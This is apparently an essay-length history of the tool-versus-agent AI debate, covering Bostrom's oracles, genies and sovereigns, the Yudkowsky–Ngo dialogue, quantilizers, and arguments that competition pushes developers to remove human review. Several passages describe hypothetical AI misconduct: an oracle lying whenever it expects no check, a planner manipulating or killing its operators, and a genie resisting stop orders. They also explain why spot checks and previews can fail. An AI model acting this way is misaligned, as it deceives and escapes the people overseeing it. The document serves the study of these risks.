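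Much of Bostrom's case for oracles is that people could use one they did not trust. They could ask it for a mathematical proof, which may take great insight to find but which a simple program can check. When checking takes a lot of work, they could check a random sample. If 50 of an oracle's 1,000 answers are wrong and its users accurately check 60 at random, the chance that they find no mistake is about 4%, so a sample without mistakes is good evidence about the rest. This method fails when nobody can check some of the answers, because a deceptive oracle could tell the truth whenever it expected a check to be possible and lie otherwise.

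Bostrom also suggested putting the same question to several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people the answer only if they all agreed. If the oracles cannot communicate, each one that lies has to guess which falsehood the others chose, while the truth is an obvious answer for them to agree on. The method works best when there are many possible false answers. A yes-or-no question has only one, so any oracles that lie about it will agree. The method also fails if every oracle has the same faulty definition of a good answer, as Bostrom acknowledged in an endnote.

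Suppose a health ministry wants to end malaria and asks an oracle how. Armstrong imagined a similar request in *Tools versus agents*, his LessWrong post of May 2012. He expected a long list that began with killing all humans by engineered plagues, nuclear weapons or nanobots, and continued with various ways of lobotomising them. The good solutions might not appear at all. Armstrong still thought such a list very worthwhile, because the designers could see that it wasn't what they meant, correct the machine and try again.

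The oracle's main advantage for the ministry is that nothing happens until someone acts on the answer. This helps less if the recommended treatment looks good but does harm years later.

A false or misleading answer is a separate danger, as in Viliam_Bur's story of the sick man and the fatal forecast. One participant in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a LessWrong discussion, replied that this presumed an agent, and that someone would have to program such manipulative behaviour specifically. He also admitted that the more precisely he described tools, the less sure he could be that nearly all powerful AIs of the near future would be tools. Bostrom's oracles include both tool and agent designs, so his category doesn't settle the matter.

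An honest oracle could still be misused. A machine that can tell a ministry how to end malaria can probably also tell it how to win a war, and Bostrom thought an oracle could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. The operator might also do great harm by accident. Bostrom considered an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts consequences that meet a rough definition of catastrophe. This only partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry in *Dreams of Friendliness* about an oracle that doesn't warn its users, because the oracle would check only for catastrophes. It would probably still give a clear answer to a dictator who wanted to take over one country quietly.

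### Genies

A genie receives a high-level command, carries it out, and waits for the next. Bostrom compared the world economy to a weak genie that charges for its services. He could order it to deliver a pizza but not to bring peace, because it is too poorly coordinated and behaves more like a group of genies with different masters.

Giving a machine the means to act removes most of the benefit of boxing. People could build a genie that worked only inside a sealed space, but Bostrom doubted that any physical barrier would hold a superintelligence with versatile tools and materials. He also saw little reason to try, since an oracle could print a blueprint that people could inspect and build from themselves. A genie would save them some time and trouble, but that hardly seemed worth the lost protection. Domesticity could still limit a genie's ambitions to some extent.

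A genie also needs to understand people better than an oracle does. If the ministry orders it to end malaria and it takes the order literally, it could succeed by killing everyone who could catch the disease. Bostrom wanted a genie to follow the intention behind a command, interpreted in a way people would consider reasonable, and called this ideal a "super-butler".

The ministry could also ask the genie to preview its plan. If the plan involved draining wetlands where several villages fish, the ministry could refuse. Another variant works in stages, and might clear one province of malaria, then stop for a review before starting the next. Bostrom also considered a genie that would refuse commands with catastrophic results. All these variants leave a great deal of power with whoever gives the commands, and offer little protection if that person is foolish.

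### Sovereigns

A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world for broad and possibly very long-range aims. If its designers have given it the aim of protecting human health, it decides for itself whether to tackle malaria before cancer or dirty drinking water, deals with the problems in that order, and then continues to pursue its aim without waiting for instructions.

Boxing is impossible for a sovereign because its job is to act everywhere, and domesticity mostly is too. Almost everything depends on whether the sovereign has the right goals, so it needs a deep understanding of what people really want, and its designers have to get this right the first time. Bostrom noted that designers of the other castes also have to get it right the first time, though possibly to a lesser extent.

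In return, designers could build a sovereign, unlike the other types, to give no person or group special influence over what it does and to resist anyone who later tried to corrupt it. Instead of listing its values themselves, they might use what Bostrom called "indirect normativity" and tell it how to work out what to aim for, such as whatever is "maximally fair and morally right". Nobody would know in advance what that involved. He compared this to the "veil of ignorance" of the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. Rival countries that would never let one another own a genie might accept such a sovereign, because none of them could tell whom it would favour.

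### Genies and sovereigns compared

Bostrom argued that making an AI wait for orders adds much less safety than it seems to. A sovereign could have the goal of doing whatever its makers would have commanded if they had built a genie instead. It would be good at guessing those commands and could ask when in doubt, so it would behave almost exactly like a genie. A superintelligent genie, for its part, could predict its next command, so it is unclear what anyone gains by making it wait for that command.

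Bostrom thought that the ministry's ability to tell a genie to stop would help only with mild failures. If something has gone badly wrong, and carrying out the existing command has become the genie's own final goal, it will ignore an order to stop. A genie that was unable to disobey could still prevent anyone from issuing the order. Previews don't distinguish genies from sovereigns either, because designers who could build a preview for a genie could also build one for a sovereign.

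The argument depends on how well the machine predicts people. If a genie predicts the ministry's next command correctly 95% of the time, a version that acts without waiting for the command will do something unwanted about once in every 20 commands, unless it can detect when its prediction is unreliable and check first. Bostrom was writing about superintelligences, whose predictions might be almost perfect, but waiting for the next command is a safeguard with any weaker system.

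Oracles can also stand in for genies. The ministry could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them, or ask for the source code of a genie. Even a yes-or-no oracle could provide the code if its users asked whether the first binary digit was a zero, then the second, and so on. A one-megabyte program contains 8 million binary digits, so this would take 8 million questions, which a script could easily ask. A genie, in turn, becomes an oracle if people only command it to answer questions.

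Bostrom concluded that the types do not differ in what they ultimately make possible. They differ in which precautions people can take.

### The comparison table and the verdict

The main entries of Bostrom's comparison of these three types are as follows.

| | Oracle | Genie | Sovereign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Fully applicable | Partly, if the genie works in a limited space | Not applicable |
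| Domesticity | Fully applicable | Partly applicable | Mostly not applicable |
| Need to understand human intentions | Lower than for the others | Greater than for an oracle | Great |
| Ways to check it | Answers that are easy to verify; several oracles | Preview; review after each stage | Preview possible, but the goals must be right first time |
| Power it gives | Great, perhaps decisive, for the operator | Great, perhaps decisive, for the operator | Potentially great for the sponsor, but no operator can hijack it later |
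| Protection against foolish use | Limited | Limited | Designers might build some in |

Judged by the first two rows alone, oracles would be the safest and sovereigns the most dangerous, and Bostrom considered any differences in speed and convenience small by comparison. The last two rows undermine this ranking, because an oracle puts great power in the hands of an operator who might be corrupt or unwise. He therefore wrote that the safety ranking was "not so easily determined", that it might depend on the conditions in which people used the system, and that it needed more research. He saw a genie as a compromise between the other two, but not necessarily a good one, since it has many of the disadvantages of both.

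Bostrom had another reason to hesitate over oracles and genies. Domesticity gives a machine preferences that its makers don't share, such as a strong preference for having little effect on anything. So does making it place an unusually high value on correct answers or obedience. With enough care this might never cause trouble, but Bostrom thought one could argue for avoiding even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and ours. The same argument applies to a sovereign with slightly wrong goals.

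This verdict is more cautious than Armstrong's "strictly safer", but the two are compatible, because Armstrong compared what two machines might do and Bostrom also considered what their owners might do. Bostrom's argument for the sovereign also assumes that its designers succeeded in giving it good values. Such a sovereign would protect people from a corrupt ministry, but one with bad values would be just as hard to correct. The choice therefore depends on whether a dangerous operator or a mistake in the values is more likely, and the table contains no estimate of either.

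### Why an explicit agent might be more predictable

Bostrom defined his fourth type, the tool, as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour, and credited the suggestion to Karnofsky. He argued that tools might only seem safe, because a sufficiently powerful search for solutions could start to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

Bostrom thought that if agent-like behaviour could appear anyway, it might be better to build an agent on purpose. A well-designed agent would keep its values separate from its beliefs. Its programmers would then know where to find the standard it used to judge every plan, even though they could not foresee everything it would learn or every situation it would meet.

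For example, suppose the malaria system's values are in one readable component, which subtracts a point for every *recorded* death from malaria. Before anyone switches the system on, an inspector can see that closing the offices that record deaths would improve its score. The inspector does not have to guess which plan the system will choose or know anything about its model of the disease. If the values were scattered through a complicated search process, the same fault might appear only in the results.

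Karnofsky's best argument of 2012 also assumed that programmers have this kind of control, but he used that assumption to argue for tools, while Bostrom used it to argue for making the agent explicit. Neither argument helps much if people create a system by training it and cannot locate its values.

### Objections to the scheme

Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book. In *Superintelligence 15*, from December 2014, she asked what distinguished the castes and suggested two scales: goal-directedness, or how far a system acts on a set of preferences, and oversight, or how much continuing say people have in what it does. The castes do not fit neatly on these scales. Tools fall in two places, and an oracle is a kind of tool if it has no goals but a kind of genie if it is an agent that can only talk.

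Her scales also allow for a type missing from Bostrom's list, which she called an autonomous tool. She imagined a program that continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, without supervision and without trying to achieve any particular outcome. She thought such systems were plausible only for a limited range of tasks.

Grace noted that the term "sovereign" sounds grander than its meaning. She wrote that an AI that worked in an office and had no plans to take over the world would count as a sovereign, and so would you if you were artificial. Bostrom's definition requires broad aims, so an office AI that only carried out its manager's assignments would be closer to a genie. But the term covers machines with very different amounts of power, and most of what Bostrom wrote about sovereigns concerns the most powerful ones.

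Readers also had trouble applying the labels to existing machines. One commenter in the group listed search engines as oracles, industrial robots and GPS driving assistants as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns, and asked whether others agreed. Two of these look wrong by Bostrom's definitions. A GPS assistant that only displays a route is an oracle, and is almost identical to Karnofsky's example of a tool. A self-driving car that takes its passenger to an address and waits for the next one is a genie. The labels were still in use in 2024, when Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* called ChatGPT an oracle and described the custom versions that can be linked to actions as genies.

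A commenter raised a further problem with the tool category in *Superintelligence 16*, the next week's discussion. As Karnofsky had admitted in 2012, one can fit goals to the behaviour of anything. If so, calling a program a tool doesn't remove the need to work out whether its "goals" are friendly. The commenter considered defining tools as programs that always pause before the next input, but did not think this matched what supporters of tool AI meant. That definition would also make every genie a tool.

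Another reader thought that people in the group disagreed partly because none of them had fully specified the machine they were imagining. Researchers in the theory of computation can argue about a Turing machine, which has an exact definition. This reader was picturing something like a chess program with unspecified improvements, and worried about sneaking human traits into it. Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about tool AI in 2012, and Bostrom's castes are also described in English rather than defined exactly. Bostrom said in an endnote that the names were only labels for system types that seemed different at first sight, and that nobody should take them seriously as analogies.

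Grace also asked how much human oversight would slow an AI down. If people had to check on it once a day, the delay would hardly matter, but if they had to understand and approve every decision about how it used its own computing power, it could become extremely slow. She accepted that the delay might be worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe, but overseen systems might still lose to more autonomous ones, especially if the oversight mostly guarded against unlikely disasters. Bostrom's remark that the gains in speed are small makes sense for a single project choosing what to build, but it is less convincing for several companies in competition, as Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011.

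She also doubted the value of previews, because a genie would have to leave most of the future out of its summary, a problem Yudkowsky had raised about tools. A genie that roughly understood its owner's values would not propose anything blatantly terrible, and the owner would notice the remaining, subtle faults only if the genie pointed them out. A preview therefore helps when the genie suspects that some feature of the plan might bother its owner, but not when it misunderstands the owner's values without realizing it. In the malaria example, the genie would tell the ministry about the wetlands only if it suspected that somebody cared about fishing.

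One defense of genies, from an entry on LessWrong, is that people can act as further checks on a genie's decisions, which might reduce the safety problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is moral hazard, meaning that power may tempt the people who hold it. With a sovereign, this temptation comes while people are building it and deciding what it will want, whereas with a genie it continues for as long as anyone uses the machine.

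Clay Farris Naff, a science and religion writer who had joined the group, thought this sort of temptation was a serious argument against oracles. He pointed out that narcissistic, aggressive men are common and that institutions usually restrain them, but one who controlled a superintelligence would probably become a dictator. He concluded that people had a reason to want the machine to have some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command. This is close to Bostrom's own case for sovereigns, although designing a machine that can refuse such a command would require much less than giving it a complete set of values.

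One reader answered that a later chapter of the book discusses a way for an AI to work out human values by taking everyone into account, so that no individual's wishes dominate. Another doubted that people would ever be united enough for this. This reader thought they would need something like a nuclear launch system, in which several people have to turn their keys together, and that each would have to trust the others to be honest. The reader added that while people still had human enemies, an AI would only have to divide people to get the keys.

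## The argument that a plan is dangerous whoever carries it out, 2014 to 2022

Karnofsky's tool would print a plan and leave a person to decide what to do with it. In his reply of June 2012, Yudkowsky mostly criticized how such a program would choose and explain its answer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added the simpler worry that a bad plan can do as much damage when a person follows it as when a machine does. Yudkowsky went further in 2021 and 2022, arguing that what makes a plan powerful enough to change the world also makes it dangerous.

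### Bostrom's two dangers

Programmers usually know how to do a task before they write a program for it. Bostrom was interested in tasks that nobody knows how to do, for which people could write a test of success and have a program search for anything that passes it. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he warned that such a search could discover dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned.

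A solution can pass the test without being what its users want. In an invented example, a water company asks a tool for the cheapest pipe lining that keeps bacteria below a legal limit. The tool recommends a lining that slowly releases a metal into the water. The metal kills the bacteria but also damages the customers' kidneys over twenty years. The tool only provided the recipe, but the customers fall ill just as they would if a robot had installed the lining.

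Agent-like behaviour could appear earlier, while the program is still looking for an answer. As Yudkowsky had argued in 2008, a hard search involves many choices about how to search. Bostrom suggested that a sophisticated enough program might plan these choices, and that its plan might begin with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. It would take these steps before it showed anyone anything to review.

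Like the drives of Omohundro's chess robot, this requires a program that can model and affect the world outside its own calculation. Many search programs can do neither. An engineer can pause a constraint solver, the kind of program that fits lessons into a school timetable, and work out exactly what it will do next, even though she can't guess the final timetable. It is harder to be sure about a program trained on examples, as Karnofsky had recognised by 2016.

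### Two circuits from blind search

Bostrom's evidence that searches return strange answers came from evolvable hardware, a field in which programs design electronic circuits by trial and selection. The program starts with random designs, sets up each one on real components, measures how well it works, and keeps the best. It then makes altered copies of those, tests them, and repeats the process, often for thousands of rounds.

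In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used this method to build a circuit that distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. It ran on a chip made of a grid of logic cells whose connections software can rearrange. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock to time the signal, but Thompson's had none. According to a Hacker News comment by rkagerer, the final circuit used 37 logic gates, was more compact than anything a human engineer would have designed, and relied on physical quirks of the chip it had evolved on. Five of its cells had no wired route to the output, yet the circuit did not work without them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* suggests that they most likely affected the rest of the circuit through magnetic fields. The circuit also seemed to use voltages between on and off, which digital chips normally ignore.

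Jon Bird, also of Sussex, and Paul Layzell, of Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, got a stranger result. They used an "evolvable motherboard", which Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) describes as a board of electronic switches that a computer sets to connect components in different ways. Their program selected for an output that oscillated, so they expected it to build an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, they found after some investigation that it had built a radio. The circuit used the metal tracks on the board as an antenna, picked up an extremely faint signal from the machines around it, and amplified it with its transistors. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell were interested in what this could teach biologists about how new senses evolve.

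Both circuits passed their tests, and neither harmed anyone. They are good evidence that even a blind search finds solutions its designers would not have considered, but they don't show that such solutions tend to be harmful. Both were also tested on real hardware, where the circuits could use any physical effect in the room. A planner that tests its plans in a model of the world can exploit only what the model contains, including the model's mistakes.

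The radio is most useful as an example of why it matters to check how a design works. It would have passed any number of tests in that laboratory but failed in a room with no computers nearby. The researchers learned this only because they investigated how it worked.

### A planner that only writes things down

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated the difficulty of AI safety in a text chat. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), moderated. Early in the transcript, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), they discuss something very like Karnofsky's tool.

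Ngo asked Yudkowsky to imagine a system that plans much better than any human but only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the system would choose which plans to write. He thought that if it searched through possible courses of action and selected the ones with high-scoring outcomes, it was already doing the dangerous part. He imagined a superintelligence that designs nanomachines (molecule-sized machines), and saw no obvious difference in safety between letting it send DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having its operators read the sequences and retype them into an email.

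Ngo pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without aiming at any result, and asked why a planner couldn't choose plans in the same way. Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a route to an outcome, and anything that produces good plans has to select them for where they lead. He called this selection "consequentialism" and argued that planning requires it, whatever kind of system does the planning. The Outcome Pump in his 2007 essay was deadly even though it had no mind.

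Ngo next suggested a more careful design, a planner that would receive a goal and a description of a situation, real or not, and work out a plan for that situation. It would reason about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he doubted that training a system on hypothetical problems would reliably produce one whose goals concerned only hypothetical problems. A plan that would kill or manipulate its readers in the imagined situation might also do so in the real one. And if someone described the real world to the planner as the hypothetical situation, it would become dangerous without any internal change.

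Soares said that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky accepted that there was one, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the frightening version. Tallinn had said much the same in 2011 about his master program. Yudkowsky added that a system so similar to a dangerous agent would probably have some of the same dangers even without that line.

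Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be lethal in a system that could design nanomachines, because it would be enough to finish a thought about how to kill the operators. Ngo also suggested limiting the output to a short, high-level description. Yudkowsky replied that a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" would fit that limit and be perfectly safe. He said the danger came from how hard a system had to work to find its plan, so shortening the output would not remove it.

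### Plans that stay on course

After the second session, Soares wrote a summary that tried to make the argument without relying on agents. He imagined a plan for founding a company that would bring wealth and acclaim to virtually anyone who followed it. Rivals and markets differ from one attempt to the next, so the plan can't be a fixed list of steps. It has to include ways to notice trouble and get back on course, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding competitors' psychological weak points and putting pressure on them. Soares wrote in the dialogue that such a plan is, in a sense, "scary regardless of its source". The plan's ability to stay on course shows that it is aimed at some goal, but doesn't show that the goal is good.

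He anticipated the reply that, in practice, people and an AI would revise the plan together as they went along. He counted that arrangement as a plan too, because if it works, it also steers events towards a target despite obstacles. This is a problem for safety because people want the plan to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop it or change its target.

The startup example is persuasive because the obstacles are people. A 20-move solution to a scrambled Rubik's Cube also works every time but endangers nobody. A plan that has to succeed against rivals, voters or regulators needs ways of overcoming them, but the only hard part of a plan for a new battery may be the chemistry. The danger in Yudkowsky's nanomachine example is instead that the finished product would be powerful enough to kill people.

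Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the dialogue for his newsletter, stated the claim about consequentialism more modestly. In Shah (2022), consequentialism is the simplest way to get plans that remake the world, so people will probably get them that way first. Yudkowsky kept insisting on the words "by default". He thought people could in principle build a powerful planner without these dangers, but would not work out how in time. He also asked Shah not to call the claim about consequentialism his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions. Their emails appear in Shah and Yudkowsky (2022), *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*.

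### Plans that nobody can check

A person who reads a plan before it takes effect adds safety only if they can recognise a bad one. On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, several of which concern this kind of checking. He was thinking of what he called a "pivotal act", an action drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

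In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the list, he argues that an AGI smarter than people in some field will consider options they would not think of. Its outputs also have to pass through the real world, which people only partly understand, before they have their full effects. And if people could carry out a pivotal act using what they already knew, they could do it today. An AGI's plan for one must therefore rely on facts that it has worked out and they have not, so they cannot predict everything the plan will do.

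Yudkowsky compared this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. Even with an accurate drawing, they would not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physics that nobody knew yet. They could build it and feel the air, but Yudkowsky argued that testing a plan this way fails if the plan is bad enough, because it kills everybody the first time and nobody learns from the result.

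He also wrote that if you can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field. This is too strong as a general rule, since proofs are often much easier to check than to find. Yudkowsky had conceded something like this to Ngo. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem were enough to save the world, producing it would immediately become the obvious line of research, but he didn't know of any pivotal act like that. For more ordinary tasks, researchers have since begun to measure how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes.

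A plan may also include building an agent. MIRI's edition describes an AI that designs a nanosystem and hides the code for a new superintelligence inside it. The same thing could happen with nothing hidden. Suppose the health ministry in the malaria example asks a tool for advice, and the best-scoring plan is to install software that watches for outbreaks and orders spraying by itself, because outbreaks spread faster than officials can meet. The ministry reads the plan, likes it and installs the software, so it ends up running an agent even though it asked only for advice.

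### Ten harmful plans in a million

The chance of getting a harmful plan depends heavily on how a program chooses. In a hypothetical case, a program considers a million plans, of which ten are harmful. Those ten have the highest scores, perhaps because they save the money needed to avoid the harm. A random choice would give a harmful plan once in 100,000 times, but a program that reports the highest-scoring plan would give one every time.

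A reviewer might then check the plans, catching 90% of the harmful ones, independently for each plan, and never rejecting a harmless one. The program shows its best plan first, and each time the reviewer rejects one, it shows the next best. The chance that the reviewer catches all ten harmful plans is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a harmful plan gets through about 65% of the time.

A reviewer who caught 99% would cut this risk to just under 10%. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 90% would achieve the same, provided the two made unrelated mistakes. But the ten plans might all have the same flaw, such as a poison that takes twenty years to show its effects. A reviewer with a 90% chance of knowing about the poison has a 90% chance of rejecting all ten plans and a 10% chance of approving the first. A second reviewer with the same training would hardly help. The user could also give up after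 the first rejection, which would keep the risk at 10% but leave the user without a good plan.

The example puts the harmful plans at the top by assumption. For the argument to work against a real tool, all of these premises have to hold:

- The task is so hard that only plans from the extreme top of the ranking will do it.
- The score leaves out something people care about, and plans that sacrifice it tend to score better.
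- Reviewers can't reliably recognise the harmful plans.
- People can't stop a harmful plan and repair the damage once they notice what it is doing.

If the last premise is false, a bad plan may still do harm, but people can learn from it and fix the program, as Karnofsky expected them to.

### Ngo's case for weaker planners

Ngo mainly doubted that useful work needs such a strong search. He expected AI systems to become much better than people at understanding the world, and at AI safety research, before they became dangerously good at seeking power. People evolved to survive in a harsh environment and compete with each other, so it is unsurprising that human intelligence comes with ambition, but nobody has to train an AI under those conditions. He began his written case, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, by observing that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with far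 less general ability than people had thought necessary.

Yudkowsky replied that abilities are harder to separate than they look. His analogy in the dialogue was that a system that drives red cars would have to be almost identical to one that drives blue cars. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, but they could also build nuclear power stations. He expected a system that learned to do science in a sufficiently general way to be close to one that could take over the world.

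Ngo pointed to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, which could do various kinds of reasoning but did not act much like an agent and lost track of what it was doing over longer stretches of work. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns. He suspected that some other kind of system would reach superintelligence before larger versions of GPT-3 did, though he said he could be wrong. Ngo also asked how predicting the way proteins fold, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently learned to do, differed from designing nanomachines. Yudkowsky said the question might be central to their disagreement. He did not believe the two tasks needed the same kind of thinking, but said that if they did, perhaps people could safely use the next AlphaFold to build nanomachines.

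They agreed that a weak enough system is safe, but disagreed about whether a safe system could do anything that mattered. Yudkowsky argued that it had to be capable of a pivotal act, because anything less would leave somebody else free to build the dangerous system. A company that wants a better drug needs much less, and the argument about plans gives it little reason to avoid tools unless it also accepts Yudkowsky's view of what other developers will do.

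### Grace's objections

Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on Bostrom's book, questioned the wider case for AI catastrophe in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Among other things, she disputed the idea that an AI with a slightly wrong picture of human values must produce something terrible. Her example was programs that learn from photographs to generate pictures of human faces. They do not usually leave out a feature such as the nose, although a person trying to describe a face in a list of rules might well omit something important.

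This bears on the premise that the score leaves out something people care about, because a score learned from many examples may leave out much less than one written by a person. The reply is that a face generator produces a typical face, whereas a maximiser looks for the most extreme one. When researchers have searched for the image that a recognition program scores highest for some object, they have often found patterns that look nothing like the object. A program can therefore recognise normal good plans very well and still give its highest score to a strange one.

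Grace also thought the general argument proved too much, because it would apply to corporations. They are more capable than any individual and pursue goals that differ from other people's, but they have not wiped out humanity. However, their plans come from people, who have ordinary human limits and can object, resign or tell the police. The comparison is more reassuring about a tool whose plans a company discusses and carries out step by step than about an agent that doesn't need the company.

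### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, had already proposed a way to use a score without always taking the top plan. Her paper on quantilizers, from 2016, describes a program that picks at random from the best-scoring plans. It works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability. It might represent the plans that a competent person would come up with.
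2. Rank the plans by their expected score.
3. Keep the best fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the top 1%, and discard the rest.
4. Choose among the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

In the invented case, all million plans start out equally likely. The top 1% contains 10,000 plans, including the ten harmful ones, so on average one pick in 1,000 from that group is harmful.

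| How the program picks | Chance of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| At random from all million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 1 in 100 |
| At random from the top 20 plans | 1 in 2 |
| Always the best-scoring plan | Certain |

Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* makes each remaining plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it was under the base distribution. For the top 1%, that is 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000. This guarantee covers every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of, so long as the base distribution rarely leads to them.

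A quantilizer also makes the reviewer much more useful. If the reviewer checks each pick from the top 1%, and the program picks again after a rejection, the chance of ending up with a harmful plan falls to about 1 in 10,000. The same reviewer let a harmful plan through about 65% of the time when the program always offered its best-scoring plan first.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If competent people would often suggest handing the job to an autonomous agent, such plans are already common, and choosing from the top 1% may make them more common. Small risks also add up, so someone who used the program 1,000 times without a reviewer would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful plan.

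Hard tasks are the most serious problem. If only the top 20 plans in the invented case would work, a program that picks from the top 1% will almost always choose one that fails. Narrowing the choice to those 20 makes half the picks harmful. Yudkowsky believed that a pivotal act required abilities noticeably beyond any human's, so very few of the plans in a distribution of what people might suggest would work.

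## Whether developers built tools or agents, 2012 to 2026

Reviewers and quantilizers help only if a program stops to show someone its plan. Whether programs do that depends on what developers choose to build, and in 2011 and 2012 the two sides disagreed about what developers would build.

Karnofsky thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default, because almost all software could run that way. He expected developers to reach a capable AGI sooner by building tools, and not to let one act until they were very confident that doing so was safe. Tallinn thought a trivial master program could turn any good predictor into an agent, and that competition would push developers to stop making their systems wait for human instructions. Yudkowsky gave no dates but pointed out that people already let software act whenever asking a person was too slow.

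### Gwern's case for agents

The most detailed argument that tools would lose out to agents came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He gave two reasons, one about money and one about learning. The essay is dated 2016 in the "tech economics" directory on his website, and he has added to it since.

The economic reason is that having a person approve each step slows the process, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster. Gwern cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, which implies that speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part took. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast.

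In a hypothetical example, an insurance company takes ten hours to assess a large claim, nine for the analysis and one for a manager's review.

| Speed of the analysis | Time for the analysis | Time for the review | Time saved by dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10% |
| Ten times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 53% |
| A hundred times faster | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 92% |

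When people do all the work, dropping the review saves one hour in ten, and few companies would think that worth the risk. Once the analysis takes five minutes, a rival that drops the review finishes each claim about 12 times as fast. But an hour hardly matters to someone waiting for an insurance payment. The pressure to drop the review is strongest where being faster is a decisive advantage, as in trading, or where the reviewers' wages become the main cost.

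One of Gwern's examples is "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human mostly chose among moves the program suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

A less obvious example is YouTube, which used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to a reinforcement-learning method that took the later effects of each recommendation into account. According to Gwern, the method's lead author said in a 2019 talk that it had produced YouTube's biggest improvement from a single launch in two years, because "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Both versions show a list of videos that the user is free to ignore, but the second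 chooses the list for its effect on the user, which is what Yudkowsky had feared from a program that chooses its own explanations.

Gwern also thought that people accept advice only as a substitute for having the task done for them. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive than get excellent directions. He accepted that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but he expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

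His other, more original argument was that agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to study, and how long to think about it, learns more from the same effort. Suppose a program has to find a new glue's melting point, to the nearest tenth of a degree, among about 1,000 possibilities between 0 and 100 degrees. If the program chooses each test, it can try the middle of the remaining range every time and finish in about ten tests. It would need on the order of a thousand if it had to learn from tests that somebody else ran at random temperatures.

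Gwern found similar advantages throughout the design of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. Networks do better when they can focus on the important parts of an input, spend longer on hard questions, or choose the examples they would learn most from. A robot arm moving at random would probably never grip anything, so a program given only a record of its movements would have no successes to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players. It then played against itself, reached positions that were not in its data from human games, and went from professional to superhuman strength.

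He also offered what he called a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, so it can do whatever a tool does and should never perform worse. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only performance, and doesn't show that an agent that *could* behave like a tool will do so.

Gwern weakens the argument about learning by counting very different things as actions. Karnofsky would not have asked for a person to approve a network's choice of which part of a photograph to examine. He had already allowed his tool a few simple, safe actions chosen in advance, which might well include asking for another labelled photograph. AlphaGo did have to act in order to learn, but only on a simulated board, and the finished program could print its chosen move instead of playing it. So Gwern gives good reasons to expect developers to train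 systems by letting them act, but weaker ones to think that the finished product has to be an agent.

Gwern also disputed Karnofsky's favourite example, arguing that Google Maps does try to maximise traffic and advertising revenue. He had no doubt that Google constantly tested different versions on its users to increase usage. Drivers also follow the routes and send back data about the resulting traffic. He called the system a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. That reasonably describes Google and its software together, but Google can select versions for commercial reasons without the route planner itself aiming at anything beyond a short trip.

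Stuart Armstrong thought a tool's advice might itself push people towards agents. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagined a person asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources the person controls. The tool may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, did not think that the most capable AI had to be an agent. His 2019 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described AI development as it already worked. Developers do research, which consists of many separate tasks, and their products perform tasks for users. He called these products services.

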